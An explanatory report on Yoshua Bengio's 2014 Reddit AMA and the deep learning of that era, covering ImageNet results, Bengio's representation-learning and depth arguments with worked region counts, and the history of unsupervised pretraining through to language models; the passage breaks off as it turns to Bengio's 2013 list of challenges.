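# Yoshua Bengio's 2014 AMA on r/MachineLearning: his ideas at the time and his later views on AI risk

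## The session and the state of deep learning in early 2014

In early 2014 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, answered questions from readers of r/MachineLearning, a forum on Reddit. Bengio was one of a small group of researchers who had developed deep learning, the training of neural networks that learn several successive levels of representation from data. The session covered deep learning and, more broadly, representation learning, which means learning useful features from data instead of having people design them. It also covered a training method called unsupervised pretraining and the future of the field. The text of the thread was not available, so this report describes no exchanges from it and bases its account of Bengio's views at the time on what he published or told reporters around then.

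### The AMA and its forum

Reddit consists of user-made sections called subreddits, each usually about one interest, where members post links or text and vote and comment on them. An AMA, short for "Ask me anything", is a public question-and-answer session in one Reddit thread. In slides from December 2014, Nathan Allen of the r/science forum called it "essentially a crowd-sourced interview". The guest posts a short text introducing themselves, readers leave questions as comments, and the guest answers as many as they can or want to.

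Allen complained that scientists on r/IAmA, Reddit's general forum for these sessions, had to compete with actors promoting films, and that light moderation let through plenty of inappropriate questions. Specialist forums were calmer. The r/science forum started its own series in January 2014, about when Bengio's session took place. In *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of reddit's Ask Me Anything*, McCloskey (2018) recalled students, teachers and working scientists questioning a researcher's methods and getting a full reply minutes later, with no character limit.

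r/MachineLearning had a narrower public. A list of its most popular posts from a couple of years later, KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, October* (2016), has a new kind of neural network from the London company DeepMind next to an online course and somebody's self-driving toy car. The forum was probably still small in 2014. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, an entry in a directory of online communities, gives about 3.1 million members today and yearly figures of 7,000 for 2013 and 11,000 for 2014. The yearly figures add up to roughly the present total, so they look like new members per year. A third-party directory is weak evidence for anything more exact than that.

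Several other prominent researchers held AMAs on r/MachineLearning over the next fifteen months. Yann LeCun of New York University and Facebook held his in May 2014. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* includes readers' questions about which research areas suit a beginner, how to work with techniques that have almost no mathematical theory behind them, and which problems the field had to solve within five to ten years. Deniz Yuret's *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* (2014) reproduces LeCun's advice to students, which begins with taking as many mathematics and physics courses as possible.

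Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Google followed with an AMA in November 2014, much of it about the brain. One reader asked whether anyone was closer to understanding biological models of computation. Hinton thought the success of deep learning made it more credible that brains learn in a similar layered way, but he said researchers were "probably a long way from understanding how the brain does this", according to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA*.

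Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran a neural-network laboratory in Switzerland, answered questions on the forum in March 2015. In the most popular question, a reader complained that his group did not release the code behind its competition wins, and Schmidhuber conceded that it had published less than it could have. Another reader asked about the threat to mankind from artificial superintelligence. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* records his guess that people would have no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than themselves, and his hope that such systems would mostly take an interest in each other. By the spring of 2015 at the latest, the forum's readers were asking people who built the technology about AI risk.

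Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, both of the Chinese search company Baidu, followed with an AMA in April 2015. Analytics Vidhya's *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015) is mostly about careers, including whether one needs a PhD, what to study after Ng's online course and how to build a portfolio. All these reports are selections, and a site for people learning data science would naturally pick the career advice. Still, they show that readers moved freely between technical detail, job prospects and guesses about the next twenty years.

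### Bengio in early 2014

Bengio received his doctorate from McGill University in 1991, worked at MIT and AT&T Bell Laboratories, and then returned to Montreal to teach. When a reader asked Schmidhuber why he never appeared alongside Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, Schmidhuber described them as a trio of long-term collaborators. Their laboratories were near the border between Canada and the northeastern United States, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, helped fund them. LeCun told his own questioners that the Montreal group had concentrated on unsupervised learning (explained below) and had applied its methods to text more than to images.

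By the time of the session, Hinton and LeCun had gone to industry, at least in part. In March 2013 Google acquired DNNresearch, a start-up Hinton had formed with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). That December LeCun agreed to direct Facebook's new AI laboratory while remaining a part-time professor, as *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013) reported. In the last week of January 2014, Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, which had not yet released a product.

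Bengio explained that price in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (29 January 2014), the closest thing to a record of his views at the time of the AMA. He estimated that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still graduate students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind. By that estimate, Google had just acquired nearly a quarter of the world's deep learning experts. This is one person's estimate, and he surely defined "expert" strictly, but he was in a good position to make it.

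Bengio was the only one of the three who had not joined a company. "I just didn't think earning 10 times more will make me happier," he told the magazine. As a professor, he could choose what to work on and pursue very long-term goals. Companies were funding him anyway because they could see that they would soon run out of people to hire, and he planned to go from four graduate students to 15 that year. University Affairs' profile *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024) adds that he sensed the pitfalls of AI when his colleagues left for companies that made their money from advertising. His comments to the magazine in January 2014 don't mention this, so the account relies on his memory ten years later.

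The magazine's reporter raised the question of power, wondering what the first company with a true AI would do with it. Bengio, whose view later changed greatly, was not worried at the time. He said companies wanted to apply machine learning to their own tasks, and that such efforts were "on the way towards AI, but still far from it".

### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function built out of many small, simple ones. Each small function, called a unit or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed rule. A common rule by 2014 was to keep the sum if it is positive and put out zero otherwise:

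output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that the unit also learns. Such networks only loosely resemble the brain. Bengio explained to lay readers in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* that they do not mimic precisely how real neurons work and are based instead on general mathematical principles.

A network's units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Its outputs become the inputs of the second layer, and so on up to a final layer whose outputs are the answer, such as a probability for "leopard" and another for "container ship". A network is deep when it has several layers between the data and the answer. The weights hold everything the network has learned. They usually start as small random numbers, so the network's answers are useless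 before training.

Training changes a network's weights so that its answers improve. Backpropagation is the method for calculating those changes, and a network with two weights can illustrate it. If the input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, the first unit outputs 1. The second weight is 3, so the network's answer is 3. The right answer is 1, so the error, measured as the squared difference, is 4.

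Training works backwards from the error. Raising the answer slightly would raise the error at a rate of 4, twice the difference between 3 and 1. The second weight multiplies an input of 1, so raising it would raise the error at a rate of 4 × 1 = 4. The first weight multiplies an input of 2, and the second weight then multiplies the result by 3, so the first weight's rate is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Each weight is then lowered by a small fraction of its rate, say one hundredth, which takes the second from 3 to 2.96 and the first from 0.5 to 0.26. The answer is now about 1.54, and the error has dropped from 4 to roughly 0.29.

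A real network repeats this with millions of weights and examples. Working backward from the answer to the data gives the share for every weight in one sweep, whereas nudging each weight separately to see its effect would take millions of runs per step.

The example was a case of supervised learning, in which the network learns from data that come with the right answer, called a label. If a photograph is labelled "strawberry", training pushes the network towards that word. In unsupervised learning the data have no labels. LeCun described it in his AMA as discovering the internal structure of the data and the dependencies among its parts. People have to write labels, usually for pay, so labelled data cost more than unlabelled pictures and text, which are nearly free.

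### The 2012 ImageNet result

None of this was new in 2014. Several groups had discovered backpropagation by the 1980s, and it caused great excitement, but they then found networks with many layers very hard to train. Many researchers concluded that training a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult. Most computer vision specialists believed that people had to design vision systems by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task.

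A contest changed their minds. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each image had only one official label even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple, so an entry could offer five guesses per image and scored a miss only if all five were wrong. The share of misses is the top-5 error. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own record, gives these winners for the years before Bengio's session:

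| Year | Winning team | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed image features with a separate classifier | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Hand-designed image features with a separate classifier | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision | Deep neural networks | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several deep neural networks, averaged | 11.7% |

The 2012 runner-up, which used the older approach, had an error rate of 26.2%, no better than the 2011 winner's. The established methods had apparently stalled, while the deep learning entry cut the error by nearly ten points. Nobody had entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

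Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built SuperVision and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network, now usually called AlexNet, had eight layers of weights, 650,000 units and 60 million learned parameters. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning that they applied the same small sets of weights across the whole image, so a pattern learned in one corner could be recognised in another. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, with about 90 passes through the training images. The 1.2 million images were too few to determine 60 million parameters, and the network tended to memorise its examples. To reduce this, the researchers cropped and mirrored the pictures to make new ones. They also switched off a random half of the units in two of the upper layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on any particular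 other unit.

Some accounts give a lower figure, 15.3%, for the same win. A single network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five lowered it to 16.4%. Adding two more networks, first trained on a much larger set of about 15 million ImageNet pictures, lowered it to 15.3%. Only the 16.4% figure is a fair comparison with entries that used no outside data.

The field adopted deep learning quickly after the 2012 ImageNet contest. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton later wrote that mainstream vision and machine-learning researchers had largely abandoned such networks until the 2012 contest. Speech recognition also contributed to the shift, and Bengio's *Scientific American* article dates the first deep learning products, which were for understanding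 speech, to 2012. But ImageNet gave outsiders a public score that was hard to explain away, and Google acquired the 2012 winners' company within months of the contest.

Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed the long delay to a lack of labelled data and computing power. More of both had been enough to make the old method work. Their result came from purely supervised learning. They left out unsupervised pretraining to keep the experiments simple, although they expected it to help. The success that brought deep learning its new audience therefore did not depend on unsupervised learning, on which Bengio's own group had spent most of its effort.

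## Representation learning and the case for depth

Bengio's case for deep networks rested on how they represent data rather than on a particular training method, so it applied to AlexNet's supervised training as much as to his own group's unsupervised methods. He had published most of this argument before the AMA, and in February 2014 he and three colleagues added a theorem about depth.

### Three terms and their rivals

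A representation is the list of numbers, or features, that a program uses to describe an input. Representation learning replaces hand-made features, like those of the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011, with learned ones. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) acknowledged that hand-made features make good use of human knowledge. But they take a lot of labour, and he thought the need for them showed a weakness in the algorithms, which could not pick out the useful information on their own.

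A distributed representation describes an input by many features at once, each of which can vary separately. For a face, these might include glasses, a beard and a hat. In *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review published in a journal in 2013, Bengio, Courville and Vincent contrasted this with methods that match a new input to stored cases. A nearest-neighbour program gives a new face the same answer as the most similar stored face. Kernel machines of the common Gaussian type compare the new face with many stored ones and give the closest the most weight.

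A shallow network, unlike a deep one, has only one hidden layer of units between the data and the answer. Mathematicians had proved by 1989 that one hidden layer, if it is big enough, can approximate practically any function. Depth is therefore not needed to approximate these functions, but Bengio claimed that a deep network might need far fewer units and training examples.

### The argument from underlying factors

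The argument rests on the premise that a modest number of underlying factors produce the data we observe. In a photograph, these include the light sources and the shapes and materials of the objects. The factors interact in confusing ways (a shadow can look like the edge of an object), but they tend to change independently of one another.

If ten yes-or-no factors describe a face, there are 1,024 possible combinations. A nearest-neighbour program relies on smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs have similar answers, so it needs a stored example near every combination where the answer might change. A program with a feature for glasses can learn that feature from any faces with and without glasses, regardless of beards or hats, and then apply it to combinations absent from its training data. Bengio and colleagues called this re-use, and their argument depends mostly on it.

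The case for depth also assumes that factors form a hierarchy, with abstract concepts built from simpler ones. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) illustrates this with the standard example from vision. The first layer detects edges, the next combines edges into parts of objects, and higher layers combine parts into objects, which lets many object detectors share the same part. A shallow network has to build each object detector directly from the first layer's features.

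The argument's weakest premise is that a program can learn about one factor without seeing all the settings of the others. If someone assigned answers to the 1,024 faces by tossing a coin, knowing 1,000 of the answers would not help predict the other 24, and re-use would have no benefit.

### Counting regions

Bengio's group measured the gain from re-use by counting the regions into which a network can divide its inputs. If each input consists of two numbers, it is a point in a plane. A unit that computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) outputs zero on one side of a straight line and a positive number on the other. The lines from several units divide the plane into regions, and the pattern of active units identifies the region a point lies in.

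With no lines there is one region. Now add a line to a plane that already has m lines, no two of them parallel and no three through one point. The new line crosses all m old ones, which cut it into m + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. So the first line adds one region, the second adds two, and the tenth adds ten, for a total of 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56. For inputs with d dimensions the lines become hyperplanes, and N of them in general position make

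regions = C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d)

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N. Ten units make 56 regions in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten, one for every possible pattern of active units.

Ten nearest-neighbour prototypes make ten regions in any number of dimensions, since each region is the set of points closest to one prototype. A line in the plane takes three numbers to specify and a prototype takes two, so the 30 numbers that specify ten lines could instead specify 15 prototypes. This hardly narrows the gap, since 15 prototypes make only 15 regions.

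Bengio often described the gain as 2^N regions from a number of parameters proportional to N. That is the best case, and it requires at least as many input dimensions as units. With only two input dimensions, a hundred units make at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2^100. The restriction matters less for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

### What a second layer adds

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014), with Bengio as senior author, extended the count to deep networks. The proof treats a layer as folding space. Two units can compute the absolute value of a number as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which gives 3 and −3 the same output. Doing this for both coordinates folds the plane like a sheet of paper, so that its four quadrants lie on top of each other. Any line that the next layer draws on the folded sheet appears four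 times when the sheet is unfolded.

More units make more folds. A layer of ten units with two inputs can use five units per coordinate and fold each coordinate five times, which stacks 5 × 5 = 25 cells on one square. Ten units in the next layer cut that square into 56 pieces, and the cut repeats in all 25 cells, making 1,400 regions. In general, the best choice of weights for L layers of n units each, with d inputs and n at least d, gives

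regions ≥ ⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)]

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The earlier paper by Pascanu and colleagues had each extra layer multiply the count by only ⌊n/d⌋, or 5 in this example, where the new bound has 25. For two inputs, the formulas give these figures:

| Total units | One layer, at most | Layers of 10, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 56 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,400 |
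| 30 | 466 | 35,000 |
| 40 | 821 | 875,000 |

Comparing networks by their number of units favours the deep network, because a unit in an upper layer has ten incoming weights and a unit in the first layer has two. With one output, four layers of ten units have 371 parameters. A shallow network within that total could have 92 units, which make at most 4,279 regions, so the deep network still has about 200 times as many. With two layers the advantage is much smaller, at 1,400 regions against 704. Montúfar and colleagues also compared the number of regions per parameter and found that it grows exponentially for deep networks and polynomially for shallow ones.

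In a small experiment, they trained a network with one layer of 20 units and another with two layers of ten to separate two classes of points along a wavy boundary. In the best of several runs, the shallow network misclassified 123 points and the deep one 24. But the deep network had more weights, and the boundary was a sine wave, a repeating pattern of the kind that folding produces easily.

### Bengio's replies to the critics

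In August 2014, a panel at the Technion, a university in Israel, debated deep learning. Bengio watched the recording and wrote the panel a long public message, which the technical blog Nuit Blanche reprinted as *Yoshua Bengio's view on Deep Learning* (2014). He defended unsupervised learning and answered the charge that nobody understood why deep learning worked. "There is already a lot of theory, but a lot more remains mysterious," he wrote, citing the region count as the latest result.

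Bengio said that depth helps "only for some target functions". He compared it to a prior, an assumption built in before the program sees any data. The gain can be large if the assumption suits the data, but otherwise there is "no real free lunch". He therefore thought it futile to demand performance guarantees without making assumptions about the data. The right depth for a network also depends on the task.

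Bengio also wrote in the message that he was "horrified" that some people treated deep learning as magical while others blamed it "for not being magical and solving every problem". He wanted the discussion to focus on science, which for him meant understanding how learning works.

He made the bold claim that the prior "seems to cover most of the things that humans learn about", but offered no measurement of this. *Position* (2025), a paper on functions built from simple pieces that each take few inputs, gives the claim some mathematical support. To approximate such a function of d inputs to within an error ε, a shallow network needs a number of parameters that grows as (1/ε)^d, while a deep network that follows the function's structure needs about d/ε². For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is ten billion against 1,000, leaving out constant factors. This class of functions is very broad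 because it includes every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. But the result only establishes that a suitable network exists.

### From what networks can represent to what they learn

A large number of regions does not by itself make a network accurate on new data. The 371 parameters in the example cannot set 875,000 regions independently, so most regions have to be copies of others. Pascanu and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a network with that many independent regions would badly overfit, memorising its examples and failing on new ones. This is a sensible reply, but it means that a network's quality depends on whether the copies fall where the data repeat, not directly on the number of regions. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) adds that deep networks can fit random labels. Flexibility alone therefore cannot explain why they do well on real labels.

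Training may also never find the weights that the proof uses. Montúfar and colleagues showed that small changes to those weights keep all the regions, so a network with random weights has some chance of having that many regions, but they admitted that the chance "may be very small".

In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the regions that trained networks actually use. Their main network had two inputs and three layers of 32 units, for which the 2014 formula allows at least 34.7 million regions. Before training, it had about 1,151 in the square that held the data. They then trained it on points with random labels. With 500 points, the count rose to as high as 4,341. With 10,000 points, it fell to as few as 41, and the network failed to separate the classes. Bengio's prior does not apply to random labels, so this drop is not evidence against him, but even the highest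 count was thousands of times smaller than the formula's figure.

In another test, Qi and colleagues gave three-layer networks a zigzag line to copy. In theory, a line with 16 straight pieces requires at least five units, but the smallest network that learned it had 144. None of the networks they tried, the largest of which had 192 units, learned a line with 24 pieces.

Theorists have therefore turned to what deep networks can learn from a reasonable number of examples. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) studied artificial data generated as a tree. A label at the top is replaced by s symbols, each of those by s more, and so on for L levels, with m possible replacements for each symbol. The task is to predict the label from the bottom row. They proved that a deep convolutional network, trained one layer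 at a time, can learn this from a number of examples that grows roughly as m^L. Other researchers had conjectured that a shallow network needs m^(s^L). For m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, that is 64 examples against 65,536, again ignoring constant factors. The estimate for shallow networks is still a conjecture, so the gap remains unproved.

This is close to what Bengio argued for, but it adds a condition that the region count lacks. The label has to give some hint about the low-level parts before the upper layers have learned anything. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) similarly requires each step of a hierarchy to produce a signal that can be detected in the data. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) proved that networks can learn very deep hierarchies if the training data also label the intermediate concepts, such as the wheels and windows of a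 car. He suggests that the internet supplies many such labels, which is plausible but hard to check.

Bengio's remark about how much "remains mysterious" still holds. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls present understanding "primitive", even though the 14 theorists who wrote it are optimistic about their subject. They write that engineers find most training methods by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

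### Factors and depth in trained models

The premise about separate factors has become easier to test. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what a representation must look like if a simple classifier trained on a few combinations is to handle all of them reliably. They found that it must be a sum of one vector per factor, with changes in different factors at right angles to each other. For yes-or-no factors, this structure is also sufficient. With ten such factors, 11 well-chosen examples (a starting case and ten more that each change one factor) are enough to cover all 1,024 combinations, which is a clear example of the exponential gain Bengio described.

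Real models only partly match this ideal. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models, such sums accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the relevant variation, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Models closer to the ideal were also more accurate on combinations their classifiers had not seen. This is a correlation, but it fits Bengio's argument.

The evidence on depth gives less support to the idea that layers become ever more abstract. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 language models. Across 132 models, deeper ones generally performed better, but skipping a layer in the second half of a model had little effect on its work on later words. Models also did not use more layers for questions with more steps of reasoning. When the researchers matched a shallow model to a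 deeper one, each layer corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more steps. Most of these measurements used only ten arithmetic problems, and newer models may differ. Bengio had called the exact number of layers "somewhat immaterial" because it depends on how much each layer can do. The findings fit that remark better than they fit the theorem's prediction of a large gain from every added layer.

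## Unsupervised pretraining and Bengio's expectations for the field

Before 2006, training seldom found good weights for deep networks, apart from a few special designs such as convolutional networks. That year, groups around Hinton, Bengio and LeCun got around this problem by training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data and only then giving it labelled examples. This method, called unsupervised pretraining, was going out of use by the time of the AMA, but Bengio still thought unsupervised learning was essential. Language models later proved him largely right, though they learn differently from the networks his group had built.

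### Training one layer at a time

In a deep network, the lower layers have to produce features that suit the upper layers, and the upper layers have to adapt to those features. When all the weights start out random, neither group has anything useful to adapt to. Pretraining gives each layer its own task, which it can learn without the layers above it.

The task is usually to reconstruct the input. As Bengio (2012) explained in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, an autoencoder has two parts: an encoder f, which turns the input x into a list of features, and a decoder g, which turns the features back into an input. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the copy:

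error = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

With enough features, an autoencoder could copy its input perfectly and learn nothing useful. A denoising autoencoder avoids this by learning to reconstruct each image from a copy with a random part, sometimes as much as half, blanked out. It can fill the gaps only by learning which pixels go together, for instance that a pen stroke usually continues in the same direction.

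For a network that reads handwritten digits, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Train a denoising autoencoder on the images, without labels. Keep the encoder as the network's first layer and discard the decoder.
2. Fix the weights of that layer and run every image through it, which turns each image into a list of features.
3. Train a second autoencoder on these lists and keep its encoder as the second layer. Repeat for as many layers as the network needs.
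4. Add an output layer with one unit per digit.
5. Give the network labelled digits and use backpropagation to adjust all the layers together. This last step is called fine-tuning.

Hinton's group used a different building block, the restricted Boltzmann machine. It assigns a probability to every combination of pixels x and hidden units h, each of which is either on (1) or off (0):

P(x, h) ∝ exp(Σ Wᵢⱼhᵢxⱼ + Σ bⱼxⱼ + Σ cᵢhᵢ)

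A positive weight Wᵢⱼ makes hidden unit i and pixel j more likely to be on together. Training raises the probability the machine assigns to the real images. The exact calculation would have to cover every possible image, so researchers use an approximation that compares the real images with ones the machine generates from them. Given an image, hidden unit i turns on with probability σ(cᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼxⱼ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the S-shaped sigmoid function. Many ordinary network units of the time used the same formula, so researchers could copy the weights directly into a network and fine-tune it.

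### Why pretraining helped

The method worked for several years before anyone could explain why. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, tried to find out with MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They built networks with one to five hidden layers, with and without pretraining. Earlier studies had used only a handful of random starts, which left room for luck, so they used up to 400 for each kind of network. The average test errors for the shallower networks were:

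| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random, but spread like pretrained weights | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pretrained | 1.41% | 1.37% |

Pretraining saved about 40 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, and it mattered more in deeper networks. With it, the error fell steadily up to four hidden layers. Without it, the error rose after two, and networks with five could not be trained at all. (Five layers were also worse than four with pretraining, so the method had its limits.)

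Pretraining might help simply because it gives the weights a better range of sizes. To test this, Erhan and colleagues drew new random weights with the same range, which kept the sizes but destroyed the pattern. Most of the benefit disappeared, as the middle row of the table shows.

That left two explanations. Pretraining might help optimisation by starting the network at a point from which training can reach a lower error on the training examples. Or it might act as regularisation (a measure against overfitting) by confining the network to solutions that work on new data, even if they fit the training examples less well.

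The MNIST results mostly supported the regularisation explanation. Among networks that fitted the training digits equally well, the pretrained ones did better on the test digits. Pretraining also harmed networks with small layers, which makes sense if it restricts a network, because a small network has little capacity to spare. A 2007 experiment from Bengio's laboratory had suggested that pretraining helped optimisation, but it had stopped training early. When Erhan and colleagues repeated it and trained for longer, the pretrained networks ended with a higher training error and a lower test error than the networks without pretraining.

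In a larger experiment, the researchers used a program that distorts digits to produce ten million training examples. Ordinary regularisation matters less as data accumulate, but the advantage of pretraining did not shrink. The pretrained network they examined also had a lower error on the training examples, as the optimisation account predicts. They proposed that the first examples matter disproportionately because the weights are small early in training, so the network can still move easily towards very different solutions. On this account, pretraining steers the network during this period to a good region, which it then never leaves.

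This work was unusually careful for its time. But it used small images of digits and simple shapes, and the researchers acknowledged that other data might lead to other conclusions. All its networks also used sigmoid units, which proved to be very important.

### Why the method lost ground

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit it passes through. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so five layers of sigmoids can reduce the signal to a thousandth or less, unless large weights make up for it. A rectifier, the max(0, x) unit described earlier, has a slope of 1 whenever it is on, so the signal then passes through at full strength.

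When a rectifier is off, however, its slope is zero and it passes no signal back. Bengio had long assumed that training needed smooth units, so in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio also tried a rounded version, log(1 + eˣ), in case the sharp corner caused trouble. Without pretraining, the sharp version had the lower error on all four of their image datasets. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton called this "an unexpected and pleasant surprise".

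The paper also compared rectifiers with tanh units, which have an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid's. These are the test errors with and without pretraining:

| Images | Labelled training examples | Rectifier, with | Rectifier, without | Tanh, with | Tanh, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% | 1.16% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 49.96% | 50.86% | 50.79% | 52.62% |
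| NORB toys | 233,172 | 16.46% | 16.40% | 17.66% | 19.29% |
| NISTP characters | 81.9 million | 32.86% | 32.64% | 35.89% | 36.46% |

Glorot and colleagues concluded that pretraining brought rectifier networks almost no improvement. That is fair for the two larger datasets but slightly understates the benefit on MNIST, where pretraining still removed about a sixth of the errors. Pretraining also helped rectifier networks a lot when they had only a small part of the NORB labels, though this advantage disappeared as the researchers added the rest. In another test, networks learned to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews from 10,000 labelled reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. Pretraining cut the typical error from at least 0.83 stars to 0.75.

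Better starting weights helped too. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated why training from random weights went so badly. If every layer halves the size of the signals, ten layers shrink them to about a thousandth, and if every layer doubles it, they grow about a thousandfold. Bengio described the remedy in 2013 as making the starting weights just large enough for signals to pass well both forward and backward through the network.

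So pretraining had simpler substitutes for both of its possible jobs. Rectifiers and better starting weights made optimisation easier, while large labelled datasets and dropout, which AlexNet used to switch off units at random during training, reduced overfitting. Tóth, who was outside Bengio's group, also found evidence for this in speech recognition. In *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, he used four or five layers of rectifiers without pretraining and matched the accuracy of pretrained networks.

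*How far can we go without convolution* (2015) reported that pretraining with autoencoders still had a strong effect on networks without convolutional layers, but only a minority of computer vision researchers worked on such networks by then. *Deep Learning*, a 2016 textbook that Bengio co-wrote, described unsupervised pretraining as "largely abandoned" except for language, according to a quotation on the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery.

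### What Bengio and LeCun still expected

Bengio distinguished the decline of pretraining from a defeat of unsupervised learning in an August 2014 message that Nuit Blanche reprinted. He remarked in passing that the field was reaching a point where "you don't need pre-training anymore", but he was referring specifically to generative models, which learn to produce data such as images. He had been more cautious about networks that classify in 2013, when he conceded that with very large labelled datasets it was "sometimes possible" to do as well without pretraining.

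Later in the same message he insisted that unsupervised learning was "crucial to approach AI". He argued that unlabelled data were abundant, and that a learner with good representations could learn a new category from very few labelled examples. He cited two competitions in this kind of transfer that his laboratory had won in 2011 with unsupervised methods. He also cited AlexNet's success at transfer. This is weaker support because AlexNet had learned its features from labels, so its success shows the value of good representations however they are learned. His best evidence was probably machine translation, where several groups were using neural networks to match or beat the best existing systems, and much of that work relied on unsupervised learning from plain text.

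LeCun had said much the same in his AMA that May, according to FastML. He granted that the recent successes in images and speech came from purely supervised learning, and attributed them to bigger datasets and faster computers. He said pretraining still helped when labels were few or uninformative, as in his group's work on detecting pedestrians. Yet he wrote that "everyone agrees that the future is in unsupervised learning", though he said few believed they had found a good way to do it.

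In *What Is Deep Learning And Where Is It Headed?*, Bengio called unsupervised learning crucial and added that "we do not do it right yet". His answers there seem to date from 2016, about two years after the AMA, judging by the papers they mention.

### Learning from text by prediction

The method that succeeded turns unlabelled data into questions with known answers. A language model receives a passage with a word missing, or a passage that breaks off, and assigns a probability p to every word that could fill the gap. Training then reduces

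error = −log p(actual word)

If the model gives the actual word a probability of 0.01, the error is 4.6, and if it gives the word 0.5, the error is 0.7. Backpropagation carries the error through the whole network and adjusts every layer at once. This is self-supervised learning, and nobody has to write labels because the text contains the answers.

Bengio and colleagues gave one reason this works so well. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂N bits of information. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, that is about 10 bits per photograph, so the 1.2 million labels used to train AlexNet held at most 1.5 megabytes. The photographs contained far more information, and so does text, where a model can learn from predicting each word.

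Language model pretraining resembles the earlier work of Bengio's group. A denoising autoencoder also learns to restore hidden parts of its input, and language models are still pretrained first and fine-tuned afterwards. However, researchers stopped training one layer at a time. The amount of data also changed the purpose of pretraining. In the MNIST experiments, pretraining used the same images as the later training with labels, so it added no new data, whereas a language model gets almost all its data from pretraining.

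The 2021 article also bears on the dispute over why pretraining helps. Bengio and colleagues wrote that its help with optimisation had become "much less relevant", but that its effect on performance with new data had proved very important. Erhan and colleagues had taken roughly the same position, although their experiments predated pretraining on much of the internet.

Training a language model still starts with prediction. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, the models in the depth study described earlier, learned to predict the next word or word fragment by training on trillions of them. Their developers then trained them further on example answers and feedback.

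### The challenges Bengio listed in 2013

In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio described four obstacles that kept the deep learning of the day from reaching human performance: optimisation, inference, the separation of underlying factors, and scale. He offered possible solutions to each, so the paper can be read as a set of forecasts.

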